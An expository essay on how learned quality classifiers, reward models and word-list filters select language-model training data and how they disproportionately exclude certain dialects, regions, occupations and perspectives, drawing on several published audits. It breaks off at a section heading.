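# What learned filters silently exclude from value-laden training data

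## How a learned filter chooses training data

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across trillions of tokens, most of them from web pages. Developers discard most of what web crawlers collect, and they often leave part of the choice to a learned filter, a trained model whose scores determine which texts enter a training set. Later stages, which turn the pretrained model into an assistant, use far smaller collections. Developers filter those as well, often with a reward model, which gives a response a single score for how good it is.

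Filtering lowers the cost of training and improves scores on standard tests. It also determines whose writing a model learns from. Developers have no answer key for checking that choice when the texts are moral, political or religious.

### From web crawl to training set

Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts its size at around 250 billion pages. Few developers publish what happens between the archive and the finished model, but the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, gives counts for nearly every step.

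The Olmo 3 developers began with 252.6 billion documents. They blocked addresses associated with spam and adult content, dropped pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and used a small classifier to keep only English. That left 38.8 billion documents, which deduplication cut to 9.7 billion. Two more classifiers labelled every remaining page, one by topic and one by quality. The developers sorted the pages into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20 tiers by quality score, and set how often pages from each of the 480 bins would appear in training. In their example curve, the bottom 40% of a topic never appears and the top 5% appears seven times. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion distinct web pages, about a third of the deduplicated pool and 1.2% of the original crawl.

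Rules and deduplication remove most of the discarded pages, but much of what they drop is spam or a copy of something that stays. The last cut removed some 6.5 billion pages that had passed every rule and had no near-copy left in the pool. The developers based this cut partly on quality scores, but they were also shifting the mix towards science and software and had a fixed token budget to fill.

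### Three kinds of filter

Albalak and colleagues split every selection method into a utility function, which gives each text a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses those numbers to choose texts. Common methods differ mainly in how they produce the numbers.

The simplest filter is a fixed, handwritten rule. C4, a widely used web dataset, excludes pages with fewer than five sentences. Some teams drop any document in which one repeated line makes up more than 30% of the text. Such rules are fast and anyone can read them, but they check only surface features. Albalak and colleagues note that a rule against files with very uniform line lengths, which is sensible for computer code, would probably discard a lot of poetry.

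A quality classifier selects text that resembles a reference collection. The developer chooses a collection to represent good text and trains a small model to tell it apart from ordinary web text. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and a curated web collection as the reference. The makers of LLaMA used pages that Wikipedia cites, according to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023). *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found that the best reference it tested combined OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

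The remaining kind of filter uses a language model's ratings instead of a reference collection. Rating billions of pages with a large model would cost too much, so developers use it to rate a sample, then train a small classifier to reproduce those ratings. The sample for *Gaperon* (2025), a suite of French and English models, was 500,000 documents labeled low, medium or high. The classifier reproduced these labels imperfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of about 75 out of 100. A similar process produced FineWeb-Edu, a popular dataset of educational web pages.

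The wording of the rating prompt defines what counts as quality. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to rate pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, diversity and clarity. The prompt also included instructions to mark down poor structure and exclude harmful content, so the quality score depended partly on an instruction about harm.

Two sensible definitions of quality can produce quite different collections. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compares the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which scores educational level, with one modelled on DataComp-LM, which gives higher scores to informative text. For each classifier, it lists the 1,000 web domains that supplied the most high-quality pages from the same Common Crawl snapshot. The two lists shared only 368 domains.

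Longpre and colleagues also distinguish filters that define what to remove from filters that define what to keep. A harm filter is a word list or classifier meant to remove toxic, sexual or otherwise harmful text, and it keeps everything it does not recognise as harmful. A quality classifier drops everything that does not resemble its reference text, including kinds of writing that nobody considered when choosing that text.

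### Classifier-based filtering step by step

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the standard procedure:

1. **Reference set.** The developer assembles a small collection of good documents and draws an equal number of documents from the crawl as counterexamples.
2. **Score.** A program turns each document into a list of numbers that summarises its content. The developer fits a classifier to these lists. For any new document it outputs a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the document came from the reference set.
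3. **Threshold.** The developer scores a sample of the crawl to see how the scores spread, and finds the value that only a chosen fraction of documents exceeds.
4. **Retention rate.** Documents above the threshold stay. Their share of all candidates is the retention rate.

The score has a precise meaning that is easy to miss. If the classifier is as good as it can be, then

score(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

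where p_ref(x) is how likely a document like x is in the reference set and p_web(x) how likely it is in the crawl. Documents therefore rank by the ratio of the two likelihoods. Suppose that one kind of text makes up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the web. Its score is 10/15, or 0.67. A kind that makes up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web scores 1/1.1, or 0.91. The second kind is ten times rarer in the reference set and still ranks higher, because it is so rare on the web.

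As a result, a filter can in effect discard part of its own reference set, as Nait Saada and colleagues found. They trained small language models on increasingly strict selections of data and tested them on school science questions. Accuracy generally rose as the filter tightened, but with most reference sets the models eventually became worse at predicting the reference set itself. To find out why, the researchers divided one reference set into ten parts by score. With stricter filtering, prediction kept improving for the top-scoring part but became much worse for the lowest-scoring part. Adding a neglected kind of writing to the reference set therefore does not guarantee that the filter will keep it if similar writing is also common in the crawl.

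Stricter filtering nevertheless raises scores on the usual tests. Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on different selections and averaged their results over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Keeping the top 20% of documents gave 38.7, the top 15% gave 39.8 and the top 10% gave 41.0. The choice of reference set mattered even more, since using Wikipedia as the reference and keeping the top 10% gave only 35.7. The tasks test things like textbook knowledge and common sense, and Li and colleagues list fairness among the dimensions still to be added. A developer who tunes a threshold on scores like these has a reason to tighten it but no measurement of how this affects the range of viewpoints in the data.

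A threshold can also be soft. For GPT-3, OpenAI compared each page's score with a random draw, so low-scoring pages still had some chance of being included. The reason for doing this, according to Albalak and colleagues, is that no reference collection is likely to contain an example of everything that is good.

### How a reward model becomes a filter

After pretraining, most of the training data consists of prompts and responses, which developers can filter with a reward model. A reward model learns from preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a rater preferred. The rater may be a person or another language model. To build a reward model, a developer takes a pretrained language model and adds a small layer that outputs one number instead of words. The starting model may already have been trained as an assistant. *Nemotron-Cascade*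 (2025) started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an existing assistant model, and trained it in a single pass over human preference pairs.

The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links scores to choices. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model to minimise a penalty, −log P, for the choices raters made. The penalty is 0.13 when the preferred response leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two.

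Only differences between scores enter the formula. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Because the two responses in each training pair share a prompt, a developer could also add a constant to the scores of all responses to just one prompt, and the model would fit the data equally well. The training objective therefore doesn't determine how a response to one prompt should compare with a response to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the reward model as a proxy rather than a measuring device, and cautions that its data don't fully determine the score in cases they don't cover.

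Developers still use these scores to select text. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists data filtering among the established uses of reward models. In the simplest form, best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n responses to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. This leaves the model unchanged. In rejection sampling, the developer then trains the model on the highest-scoring responses, so the reward model's scores determine what the next version learns. According to Lambert, successful implementations generate 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. Keeping one response per prompt retains 10% of them when there are 10 and about 3% when there are 30, which is as strict as the pretraining filters or stricter.

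A developer can also pool all the responses and apply one cut-off. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Picking the best response per prompt keeps one for each, but picking the five highest scores overall keeps two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best response scored 0.6, below the cut-off of 0.7. If only the fifth prompt had been about duties to one's parents, the training set would have contained nothing on that subject. The fifth prompt's low scores could also be an accident, because the training objective does not determine how scores compare across prompts.

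Choosing the highest-scoring answer also discards the disagreement among raters that the scores reflect. If, on a moral question, 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B, a well-fitted Bradley–Terry model scores A about 0.85 points higher than B. Best-of-n selection between the two then returns A every time.

A filter can also turn a small scoring error into a consistent exclusion. *RewardBench 2* tests whether a reward model arbitrarily ranks equally good answers to questions such as naming a colour of the rainbow. If "red" scores slightly higher than "green", the filter keeps "red" whenever both are among the responses. Generating more responses does not fix this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, notes that doing so can make it easier to find responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

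### Value-laden data and silent exclusion

Value-laden data is text that expresses or teaches moral, political, religious or cultural judgments. Examples include sermons, opinion columns, advice to a quarrelling family, and documents that developers write to shape a model's character, such as Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. A filter that rejects a wrong sum removes an error, but a low score for a defence of arranged marriage shows only that the text did not resemble the reference set or that raters tended to prefer something else. Even for ordinary web pages, Longpre and colleagues stress that they have no ground truth, so "quality" in their experiments means whatever the classifier scores as quality.

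Silent exclusion is removal that leaves no record in the released dataset or the trained model. The dataset contains only the texts that passed the filter. If a group's texts make up 4% of it, the group may have written 4% of the candidates and kept its share, or it may have written 10% and lost more than half of its share. Telling these cases apart requires the original pool, the filter and the threshold. Unusually, the Olmo 3 developers have published their quality classifier, which lets outsiders rerun part of the process. Li and colleagues point out that the makers of the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models released them without the training sets and with at most a coarse description of the data. Longpre and colleagues found that developers who do name their filters rarely explain why they chose them or what effect they had.

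Examining the trained model can't show what a filter removed either, because two different pools, each with its own filter, can yield the same training set and therefore the same model. If a viewpoint seldom appears in the model's answers, it may have been rare on the web, a filter may have removed it, or later training may have made it less common.

### How a strict threshold enlarges a small gap

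Suppose a pool contains one million texts, 900,000 written by a larger group and 100,000 by a smaller one. The filter's scores for both groups follow normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same spread, but the smaller group's average is half a standard deviation lower, perhaps because of dialect, subject, or a style that the reference set lacks. This gap is modest, since a random text from the smaller group still outscores a random text from the larger group 36% of the time.

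Now keep the top 10%. Measure scores in standard deviations from the larger group's average, and write Q(t) for the share of a standard normal curve that lies above t. The cut-off t has to satisfy

0.9 × Q(t) + 0.1 × Q(t + 0.5) = 0.10,

which gives t = 1.245. Above that point lie 10.66% of the larger group's texts, or about 95,950, and 4.05% of the smaller group's, or about 4,050. The smaller group's share has fallen from 10% to about 4%. For a retention rate of 1% the same equation gives t = 2.30, and about 9,740 texts from the larger group survive against 260 from the smaller.

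| Retention rate | Larger group keeps | Smaller group keeps | Smaller group's share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 51.9% | 32.6% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 1% | 1.08% | 0.26% | 2.6% |

The average gap is the same in every row, and only the strictness changes. The higher a developer sets the threshold, the more lopsided the remaining texts become, because the density of the smaller group's curve shrinks relative to the larger group's as scores rise. At a score of s, the ratio of the two densities is exp(−0.5s − 0.125). The ratio is 0.88 at the larger group's average, 0.54 one standard deviation above it and 0.32 two above it. Exclusion amplification occurs when a filter removes texts at a higher rate from a group that was already under-represented.

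*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that real scores pile up near zero with a flat tail rather than following a bell curve. The result can still hold, because a filter uses only the ranking, and stretching or squeezing the scale in the same way for both groups leaves the ranking intact. The result depends on the smaller group thinning out faster than the larger one towards the top, as it does with normal curves. If both tails fell off exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the groups would stay constant, and a stricter threshold would not reduce the smaller group's share any further. A filter's actual effect therefore has to be measured for each group at each threshold.

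### When a reward model selects value-laden texts

A developer might have a language model write thousands of essays and dialogues on how to live, score them with a reward model, and train the next model on the top few per cent.

A learned filter can narrow the range of moral perspectives in training data. Best-of-n selection can turn a 70–30 split between perspectives into unanimity, and a strict threshold can remove most examples from a tradition that scores only slightly lower. How much the range narrows depends on how reward models score these traditions.

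The quirks of the selector, the model whose scores determine which texts are kept, could grow stronger in the model trained on those texts. Lambert notes that language models acting as raters favour long answers and answers that resemble their own. A reward model trained on their ratings could pass these preferences on through the texts it selects, even when those texts are meant to teach something else.

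Language models already help define what filters count as quality, since the synthetic answers in OpenHermes 2.5 serve as positive examples for both the DataComp-LM and Olmo 3 classifiers. If each generation of models trains partly on filtered output from the previous one, a preference that entered by accident could become the standard for the next round of selection.

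## Audits that trace removed text to the people who wrote it

Outsiders can study silent exclusion by collecting texts whose origins they know, running a copy of the filter over them and comparing the results across groups. Few web pages carry reliable information about their authors, so four audits each used a different substitute: the location of a school, a website owner's self-description, the people in a picture or its caption, and dialect. The three published between 2022 and 2024 tested filters from 2023 or earlier, some of which developers have since replaced.

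### Wealth, schooling and location

The earliest of the four audits, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022), examined the quality classifier that OpenAI built for GPT-3 in 2020. The researchers rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description, using the same mix of reference text, in which the web portion came from pages linked in popular Reddit posts. Their replica sorted unseen text correctly 92% of the time. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. All the articles were student writing in one genre, and the researchers could use each school's address to link its newspaper to census, school and election records.

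For 968 of the schools, the researchers ran a regression, which estimates how the average score changes with one feature while the others stay constant. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a "point" here means 0.01. The average score was one point higher when the county was 14 percentage points more urban, or when the share of adults with college degrees was 17 percentage points higher. Doubling local home values or quadrupling the size of the school was associated with about the same increase. Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, which wealth alone would not predict.

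Each effect is small, but they add up. The fitted model predicts a gap of about 14 points between two contrasting schools. One has 2,000 students and is in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000. The other has 250 students and is in a fully rural county where 15% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $100,000. The gap can't be converted directly into a number of lost articles, because the researchers compared scores and did not simulate removal.

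The features explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and they overlap too much for the model to separate them cleanly. Rural location and home values were no longer statistically significant when the researchers added the county's 2016 Republican vote share. When they added the school's racial make-up, only home values lost significance. Adults' level of education, school size and public status remained significant in every version of the model.

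The audit also assigns an area's averages to individual writers, though one ZIP code can contain rich and poor schools, and a student may have little in common with the typical local adult. Teachers probably shape some of the articles too. All the newspapers used the same website template, so the sample probably leaves out the poorest schools, which may have no site, and the richest, which may run their own.

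### Occupations and subjects

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) relies on what website owners write about themselves. The researchers found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with an "about" page and extracted the owner's subject, social role and location from that page. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Six filters judged quality and four checked whether the page was in English. The analysis covered 50 subjects and 780 social roles, mostly occupations.

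Developers set their thresholds differently, so the researchers tried two extremes. One test kept only the 10% of pages with the highest scores, and the other removed only the 10% with the lowest. If subject and occupation made no difference, every group would have 10% of its pages kept in the first test and 10% removed in the second. The table gives the groups with the highest rates for the four quality classifiers.

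| Reference text (a model that used it) | Kept most often when only the top 10% stay | Removed most often when only the bottom 10% go |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages (GPT-3) | correspondents 38%, game developers 37%; news sites 27% | home inspectors 33%, realtors 24%; sites about homes 21% |
| Reddit-linked pages (models trained on the Pile) | game developers 43%, game designers 39%; news sites 32% | home inspectors 31%, residential property specialists 27%; real estate sites 20% |
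| Pages that Wikipedia cites (LLaMA) | correspondents 32%, mayors 30%; news sites 28% | quilters 25%, home inspectors 24%; blogs 21% |
| Wikipedia articles (part of the mix for PaLM) | laureates 35%, sopranos 33%; university research sites 26% | wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20%; cleaning services 22% |

The classifiers' preferences follow their reference text. Many Reddit links lead to software and games, and Wikipedia covers science and classical music well. Lucy and colleagues concluded that some quality classifiers work partly as topic filters. Vocabulary also affected scores. Pages from high-scoring occupations scored even higher when they used more of the trade's own words, but for the lowest-scoring occupations such words either didn't help or lowered scores further.

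Handwritten rules also removed pages unevenly. DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model removed 47% of pages from women's fashion sites and 42% of pages by jewellery designers, compared with 19% of pages from legal sites and 16% of pages by counsellors. The most common reason was that a page had fewer than 50 words. Many of the rejected shop pages listed products and probably relied on pictures.

A writer's social standing affected filtering less than the page's subject did. All five model-based quality filters removed slightly more pages by people in low-prestige occupations, though the prestige ratings came from a US survey. Individuals' pages survived filtering more often than organisations' pages, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations have professional editors. At the strict setting, the GPT-3-style classifier kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations'.

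Relying on self-descriptions introduces errors. The tool that identified roles and the one that separated individuals from organisations each had an F1 score of about 0.9. Random errors like these usually make differences between groups look smaller, so the true gaps may be larger. Selective reporting is harder to correct, because the audit covers only sites with an "about" page and only the roles their owners chose to mention. The researchers did not try to infer race or gender.

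### Regions and languages

The largest geographical gaps in *AboutMe* came from the language filters. In the lenient test, the CLD2 detector removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, although every page had already passed a looser check for English. Some detectors mistook names of products and places for foreign words. Others gave low scores to bilingual pages, such as an English page with a Chinese translation below. The gap was smaller with Gopher's rules, at 31% removed against 26%. A country's wealth had no clear relationship with its scores.

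Lucy and colleagues assigned each site to the country that its "about" page mentioned most. In a hand-checked sample, this was correct for about 79% of sites. A company that describes its export markets could easily be assigned to the wrong country.

Filters for image datasets can also favour Western sources. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audits DataComp, a benchmark built on 12.8 billion pairs of web images and captions. DataComp's main filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and texts into comparable lists of numbers, and keeps a pair if the two lists are similar enough. The researchers ran this filter on a 12.8-million-pair version of the dataset and kept the top 30%, as DataComp's creators had done.

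OpenAI had trained CLIP on English captions, and English had the highest retention rate. English made up 35.5% of captions in a random sample, and the filter kept 48% of the English ones. Since the filter kept 30% of captions overall, it must have kept about 20% of non-English captions, and English must have grown to roughly 57% of the filtered set. Among languages with at least 100 captions, rarer ones tended to have lower retention rates. Most non-Western countries also had lower rates, based on web addresses and server locations. Among English captions alone, the gaps between countries shrank and some non-Western countries had high rates, but many still had low ones.

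### Exclusion amplification

The term exclusion amplification comes from Hong and colleagues. For any two groups A and B,

(A ÷ B after filtering) = (A ÷ B before filtering) × (retention rate of A ÷ retention rate of B).

Amplification occurs whenever the larger group also has the higher retention rate.

To measure how the filter changed the gender balance, the researchers used Amazon's face-recognition service on 100,000 sampled images. It found exactly one face in about 11,000 of them and estimated each person's gender and age. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards, so the filter kept male-labelled images about 1.15 times as often as female-labelled ones. The female share of the labelled images fell from 41% to 38%.

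A second labelling method compared the faces with reference photographs of people who had reported their own gender. By its labels, the filter kept 608 of 2,444 female-labelled images (25%) and 847 of 3,070 male-labelled ones (28%). The two methods' agreement is reassuring, but both are automatic and started from the same 11,000 images. The second also relies on CLIP, the model under audit.

The gap reversed among the youngest people. Girls outnumbered boys in the pool and had a higher retention rate, so the filter amplified the shortage of boys. Race did not fit the pattern. Images that the second method labelled White made up about two-thirds of the sample, yet the filter kept them less often than images labelled Latino or Black. Only images labelled Asian were kept less often. A group's under-representation before filtering is therefore a poor predictor of how a filter will affect it.

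Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people had lower retention rates than captions with most other identity words. Keyword searches have limits, and Hong and colleagues dropped "black" and "white" from this analysis because the words mostly described clothes. A more important limit for tracing authorship is that faces and keywords identify the people an image-caption pair depicts or mentions, who may have had no part in writing the caption. The researchers also make no causal claim. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions, and a filter would then keep more of their images even if it treated everyone alike.

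### Which of these filters remain in use

Handwritten rules and language detectors have changed least. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025), which describes a model for English and Indian languages, still lists rules on word count and average word length. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, identifies English with a fastText classifier, the same kind of detector that *AboutMe* examined.

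Developers also still use the method behind GPT-3's classifier, but with different reference texts. Wikipedia performed poorly in the comparison by Li and colleagues, which gave developers a practical reason to move away from it. *The Common Pile v0.1* adapts the classifier from that comparison but sets the threshold extremely low, so that it removes only noisy text. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* sorts documents into low, medium and high quality and keeps only the high-quality ones.

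Other developers have turned to filtering by a language model's ratings. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes this newer approach but still cites the school newspaper study and *AboutMe* for the claim that quality filters exclude communities. Neither study tested such ratings, so their findings don't show which topics the ratings favor. By 2023, researchers had also proposed models built specifically to filter image data, and it is unclear how many developers still use CLIP.

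### Dialect in older and newer filters

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) audits both generations. It studies African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, including the habitual "be", as in "He be driving". Many African Americans use it, though not all do, and some other people use it too. The paper compares it with what the researchers call White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia and in news writing.

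One audit first estimated the share of documents containing African American Language in 12 training collections. It was 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, 0.007% in the original RedPajama, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. These collections also draw on different sources, so filtering can't account for the whole difference.

The researchers then tested 16 filters directly on equal numbers of documents in each variety from RedPajama-v2. The filters included copies of older classifiers, the DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers, and tools that ask a language model for a rating. Thirteen of the 16 gave African American Language lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, so at most one of the newer filters was an exception. Filtering by these scores would further shrink a group that is already rare in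 the data, although the researchers did not report how many documents each filter would remove.

The weak point of the filter test is its dialect labels. A classifier trained on tweets labelled documents as African American Language, and three native speakers with training in linguistics checked a sample of its labels from another collection, C4. They found features of the variety in 45% of texts that the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those it gave 0.9 or more. Many of the wrongly labelled texts were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The filter test used documents with a probability of at least 0.8, a range in which most of the C4 labels were wrong. If the RedPajama-v2 documents resemble those in C4, some filters may have given low scores to keyword spam rather than to the dialect. Unlike random mislabelling, this kind of error can make filters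 appear to score the dialect lower when they don't.

A second test avoids much of this problem because the researchers chose the sources themselves: interview transcripts, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. Genre clearly affects scores even within one variety of English. But the test included no mainstream English from the same genres, so it cannot show whether dialect affects scores when genre is held constant.

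The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts with features of African American English were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those texts did not seem to have a human author, and others came from companies imitating the style in their marketing. A filter could keep many such texts without preserving anything African American writers wrote.

### Whether filters only remove bad writing

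Developers can reply that filters remove bad writing, whoever wrote it. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes the making of an Arabic model, accepts that filtering may discard a little useful text because it removes much more noise. Nait Saada and colleagues also attribute the benefit of quality classifiers to the removal of poor text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* reports a check of the 25 lowest-ranked texts, which found them poorly written or uninformative. But when a filter keeps 10% of a pool, most of the texts it removes rank well above the lowest.

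If the scores measured good writing, they should agree with other judgments of it. Gururangan and colleagues tried three comparisons with their GPT-3 replica:

- **Factual accuracy.** They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from unreliable ones. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly.
- **Examiners' marks.** For 12,100 essays from an English test for non-native speakers, the correlation between marks and filter scores was only 0.12. The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored about 67 points above those on the baseline question.
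- **Literary prizes.** Poetry and drama that had won Pulitzer Prizes scored below prize-winning fiction and non-fiction, and even below a collection of self-published novels.

The researchers acknowledge that examiners and prize juries have biases too. Still, a measure of good writing should not depend so heavily on whether the text is about advertising.

If the reply is right, gaps between groups should also disappear when the texts are otherwise alike. Some audits can test this more fully than others.

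| Audit | Genre fixed? | Topic fixed? | Length fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues, comparison of schools | Yes, school newspapers only | No | No |
| Lucy and colleagues, regressions | No | Yes, 50 subjects | Yes |
| Deas and colleagues, web documents | No | No | No |
| Hong and colleagues, images and captions | Captions only | No | No |

Topic and length could explain much of the gap in scores between schools in the school study. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, the researchers found that a piece wholly about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and a piece about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. An article 8% longer would therefore gain about one point, the same as the regression estimate for a 17-percentage-point increase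 in college-educated adults. If students at wealthier schools write slightly longer articles, or write more about national politics, those differences account for part of the gap.

Length is also a problem for the dialect audit, since the documents in African American Language averaged 510 units of text and the mainstream ones 785. Nait Saada and colleagues found that some quality classifiers respond to length itself, and they retrained one on longer reference texts to reduce the effect. In the second dialect test, however, most filters scored tweets higher than lyrics, even though the tweets averaged 20 units and the lyrics 441.

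*AboutMe* offers the best evidence, because its regressions control for both subject and length. Subject mattered more than region or type of author for most quality classifiers, which supports the view that they sort by topic more than by person. But all four language filters still gave their lowest scores to pages from Asia. Within most subjects, every model-based filter except the one trained on pages that Wikipedia cites also still favoured individuals over organisations. The regressions did not include occupation, so the figures for quilters and home inspectors may only reflect what those people write about.

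The reply is therefore only partly right. Many of the gaps may come from subject and length rather than the author's dialect or background. But a page can be well written even if it is short or its subject is dull, and removing a quilter's page because it is about quilting still excludes her writing from the training set. To isolate the effect of dialect or background, auditors would need pairs of texts that differ in nothing else, and none of the four audits used them.

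### From authorship to moral perspective

None of these audits measured moral content. The closest measure in the school study is the county's Republican vote share. With other features equal, articles from a county that voted 70% Republican would be expected to score 4.6 points lower than articles from one that voted 30% Republican. But local adults cast those votes, while teenagers wrote the articles, which may be about nonpolitical subjects such as a basketball game. The researchers thought wealth and geography were a more plausible explanation than politics.

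*AboutMe* groups together sites about God and church, and these did rather well. When only the top 10% of all pages were kept, the classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites kept 14% of this group, and a filter that measures how predictable a text is to a language model trained on Wikipedia kept 19%. Self-described atheists did well under other filters, such as the GPT-3-style classifier, which kept 32% of their pages. These results don't support a simple claim that quality filters remove religion or irreligion. They also don't show which religious views survived, since a church's opening hours and a sermon on forgiveness would both fall in the same group.

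Style may be a better clue to what a filter removes. The replica of GPT-3's quality filter gave high scores to commentary on elections and lower scores to poetry, drama and writing in the first or second person. A moral tradition expressed in newspaper columns would therefore probably score higher than one expressed in testimony, verse or direct address. This is a conjecture, because none of these audits compared the same moral view in different forms.

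How much authorship matters also depends on how many people outside a group share its views. Suppose a filter cuts a group's share of the texts from 10% to 4%, removing the group's texts regardless of the views they express. If 60% of the group's texts and 30% of everyone else's express a certain view, the view's overall share falls only from 33% to 31%. If nobody outside the group expresses it, its share falls from 6% to 2.4%. Audits of authorship are therefore most informative about perspectives that few outsiders share, such as the customary ethics of a small community.

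Audits that compare retention rates across groups of writers can also miss a loss completely. A filter might keep half of each group's texts but discard every text that defends arranged marriage. Each group would have the same retention rate, so the audit would not detect the loss.

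## Audits of filters meant to remove harmful text

Harm filters act on moral content directly, while quality classifiers affect it indirectly, through style and subject. A developer who wants to keep hate speech out of a model has to decide what counts as hate, and the filter then applies that decision to memoirs, sermons and court records as well as to abuse. Most audits of these filters examine whom the removed text mentions, and one also included people's judgments of whether they would have removed it.

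### The C4 word list

The best-documented early case is C4, a web dataset built from an April 2019 crawl. Its makers deleted every page containing any word on a list written by Shutterstock, a stock-image company. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) says the company uses the list to keep words out of its search suggestions. Its staff chose the words by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They call the answer subjective and expect it to differ between cultures.

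Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) built a second version of C4 without the blocklist filter and compared the two in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The filter had cut the dataset from 395 million pages to 365 million, a loss of 8%, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, a loss of 21%. The deleted pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed.

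The rule is more likely to delete long texts because they have more chances to contain a listed word. If listed words appeared at random, on average once every 10,000 words, the rule would delete 4% of 400-word pages, 39% of 5,000-word essays and almost every novel. In practice, listed words cluster on sexual pages, so the effect of length is probably weaker.

The researchers sorted 100,000 pages deleted by the list into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. Words for sexual orientation were more likely to appear on deleted pages than words for race or ethnicity. The researchers also read a sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual, and several of these discussed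 same-sex marriage or dating.

The list also deleted 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in what the researchers call Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. These figures come from a dialect model trained on tweets, and Deas and colleagues found that web pages given such dialect labels are often keyword spam. Some of the pages counted in the 42% may therefore be lists of pornographic search terms not written by African Americans.

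Dodge and colleagues advised against word lists, but anyone who trains on C4 still uses text filtered by its word list, even if they never run the list themselves. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open dataset of three trillion tokens that includes C4. LLaMA's training data also included C4.

### What developers disclose about harm filters

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviews 55 technical reports on language models and related datasets and identifies eight ways developers deal with harmful text. Some developers train only on trusted sources such as Wikipedia, or start from links that Reddit users upvoted. Others use quality classifiers, toxicity classifiers, word lists, lists of blocked websites or human reviewers. The rest cite an internal safety policy, often without further detail.

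The survey lists no filtering approach for ten models, including Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral. It counts GPT-4 among the ten, although Soldaini and colleagues point to a passage in OpenAI's documentation about removing erotic and other prohibited text before pretraining. Reports that do mention filtering can describe it in too little detail for others to reproduce it. Google's report on Gemma, for example, mentions rules and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality content but gives no thresholds or word lists.

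Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that developers lost interest in filtering pretraining data for harm and turned to later stages of training. However, developers may have published fewer descriptions of their filtering without filtering less, which would make what they exclude harder for outsiders to notice.

### Seven rebuilt filters

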